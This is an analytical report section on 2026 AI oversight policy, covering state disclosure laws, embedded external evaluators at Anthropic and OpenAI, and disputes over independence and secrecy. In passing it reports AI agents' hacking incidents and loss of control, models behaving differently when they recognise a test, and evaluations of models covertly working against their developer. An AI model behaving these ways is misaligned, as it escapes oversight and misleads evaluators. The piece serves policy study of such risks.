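Compulsory disclosure can also fail when a company resists. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the summer's breaches under state laws on public nuisance and unfair business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI*, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

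ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general counted 80 incidents showing a loss of control. The court has not tested these claims. If the number is roughly right, the public knows about only a small fraction of the incidents.

### Other laws with similar aims

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, and New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three frameworks. The European Union takes a different approach by letting officials ask for the information they want.

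| Law | What companies must provide | Date in force or status |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Published frameworks and model reports; confidential risk summaries; incident reports within 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Published safety protocols; incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports | Enacted by October 2026 |
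| European Union, AI Act | Documents and information on general-purpose models that the European Commission requests | Commission can enforce with fines since 2 August 2026 |

Information requests suit a fast-changing subject because the Commission can ask about a new risk without waiting for a new law. But it has to know what to ask, and an official who has never heard of an internal model will not request its test results. California's quarterly summaries, by contrast, should arrive without a request.

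### Placing evaluators inside companies

Both kinds of law still let the company choose or prepare the evidence. Since September 2026, AI companies have begun to let outsiders gather evidence themselves. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, who would work inside it with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

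In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, argues that the usual test of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Such a test also gives an evaluator little information about how a company monitors its models, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

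The policy writer Anton Leicht wants the US government to secure this access. He proposes placing a few evaluators permanently in each company, where they would read internal messages and logs, question executives and sit in the cafeteria. They would also investigate incidents when the government asked. He argues that companies make the riskiest decisions, such as how to set up a training run, long before there is a product to test.

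Leicht prefers independent groups to civil servants because the groups already have the expertise, know the companies' staff, and can serve whichever department ends up in charge of AI. They would also be less intrusive inside a private company than government officials. He doubts that Congress will act soon, so he would begin with requests from the White House, which companies are reluctant to refuse. He admits that this is an objectionable way to govern. The arrangement would also depend on who is president, and the current president favours self-policing by the industry.

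Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI announced agreements with four groups on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Announced terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessments | Employee-like access; METR publishes the results |
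| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run; monitoring | Two assessments |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

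OpenAI's arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask for access to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

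Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each group and has the final say on much of what they investigate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the company has not kept its promise, but welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the partners are credible. Mowshowitz's judgement seems fairer, because six people who can examine unreleased models for four months should learn far more than METR's investigators could in six days.

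Apollo also negotiated a useful safeguard. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say publicly if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

### A figure that outsiders cannot yet check

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic discloses that its own models made the ratings. The figure matters because a company whose models do most of the research could begin to improve them much faster. But outsiders cannot see the tasks and do not know how another rater would classify them.

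Suppose that the rating model credits Claude with a share f of the tasks that a person actually led, and makes no other mistakes. If the true share is t, the published figure is

t + f × (1 − t).

If f were 10%, a published 26% would mean a true share of about 18%. But the same error rate in February would have produced a figure of at least 10%, and the February figure was under 1%. If Anthropic used the same rater and similar tasks in both months, a constant error can't explain most of the rise, though an error that grew as the work became harder to classify could.

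An embedded evaluator could settle much of this with little effort. By having people rate a random sample of 200 tasks, the evaluator could estimate the share to within about six percentage points. The evaluator would also have to examine the definition, because "leading" a project could mean anything from choosing the question to doing most of the typing. METR found in November that progress at Anthropic had sped up, but that is a different quantity, so the finding neither confirms nor refutes the 26%.

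California's experts also recommend requiring developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Computer logs record usage, so an auditor could check this figure more easily than a judgement about who led a project. Someone would still have to decide which computing jobs count as automated research.

### Secrets, security, cost and capture

Companies worry most about trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over what evaluators could publish, weeks after both endorsed editorial independence. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It now lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI says it removes only confidential information.

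The worry is legitimate, because an evaluator may later work for a rival. But details that reveal a training method can also show whether it is safe. SB 53's rule for redactions is a reasonable compromise. A company must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Evaluators' reports could follow the same rule, so a court or regulator could later check whether a redaction protected a trade secret or hid an embarrassing finding.

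Security is a related concern, because each additional person with access to a model's weights gives thieves another way to reach them. OpenAI addresses this with a secure workspace on its premises. A few evaluators add little risk at a company with thousands of employees, so the concern is a better reason to set careful rules than to keep evaluators out.

Strict rules can discourage employees from talking, though. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, their former colleagues may now hesitate to tell an evaluator about a problem.

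Cost is a weaker objection. Placing six full-time evaluators at each of the six companies that signed September's White House accord on outside auditing would take 36 people. Even at $1 million each, that would cost $36 million a year, which is very little for this industry. Qualified evaluators are harder to find than the money. Leicht considers METR the closest to a complete evaluator but warns against relying on one organisation.

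Who pays matters more. Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly, and the two firms already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. Anthropic says that evaluators should be independent, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that they should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture hardly meets.

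Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill for access may also become too friendly with it. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies in order to keep working with them. Leicht argues that this problem is worst while companies can choose whether to give evaluators access, and that evaluators could be tougher under a government mandate. He also suggests rotating evaluators, but calls capture an open problem.

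California's experts propose a more direct remedy, in which the state would license auditors, consider assigning them to companies, and revoke the licence of any that lose their independence. Assigning auditors would remove their incentive to please a client, but months of working among its staff could still affect their judgement.

People also move between these institutions. Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 report, now works at Anthropic. One author of the Carnegie report has joined the state office that receives SB 53's incident reports, and another works at Transluce, one of OpenAI's evaluators. These moves spread scarce expertise, and there is no sign of misconduct, but they are a good reason for public rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods between jobs.

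### The form in which lawmakers use evidence

SB 53 gives some clues about which documents lawmakers and their staff use. The five findings that repeat the expert report match headings in its executive summary, so the report's shortest part had the most visible effect on the wording. Another finding cites testimony from legislative hearings alongside the report. At a hearing, a legislator can ask about the one point that matters to a vote, and the witness can answer with newer information than a written report contains.

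Members of the California State Assembly also get advice from staff, whose analysis of SB 53 condenses the bill's disclosure rules into a few paragraphs and explains that the bill sets no particular safety standard. The analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law also counts serious injuries, so a member who read only the analysis would have thought the bill narrower than it is. The same passage misnames the Office of Emergency Services.

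Full reports probably matter more to the staff who draft definitions and to the agencies that carry out a law. The Carnegie report serves this mixed audience with a general first part for most readers, chapter introductions for those who want the reasoning, and detailed chapters for people putting the law into practice. This is a sensible design, but it reflects its authors' expectations and doesn't show how officials actually read.

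The traces in one state's law are weak evidence, and they don't cover private briefings, which leave few public records. But they suggest that trackers should put any essential qualification in the sentence others are most likely to copy. AISI failed to do this with its eight-month doubling time.
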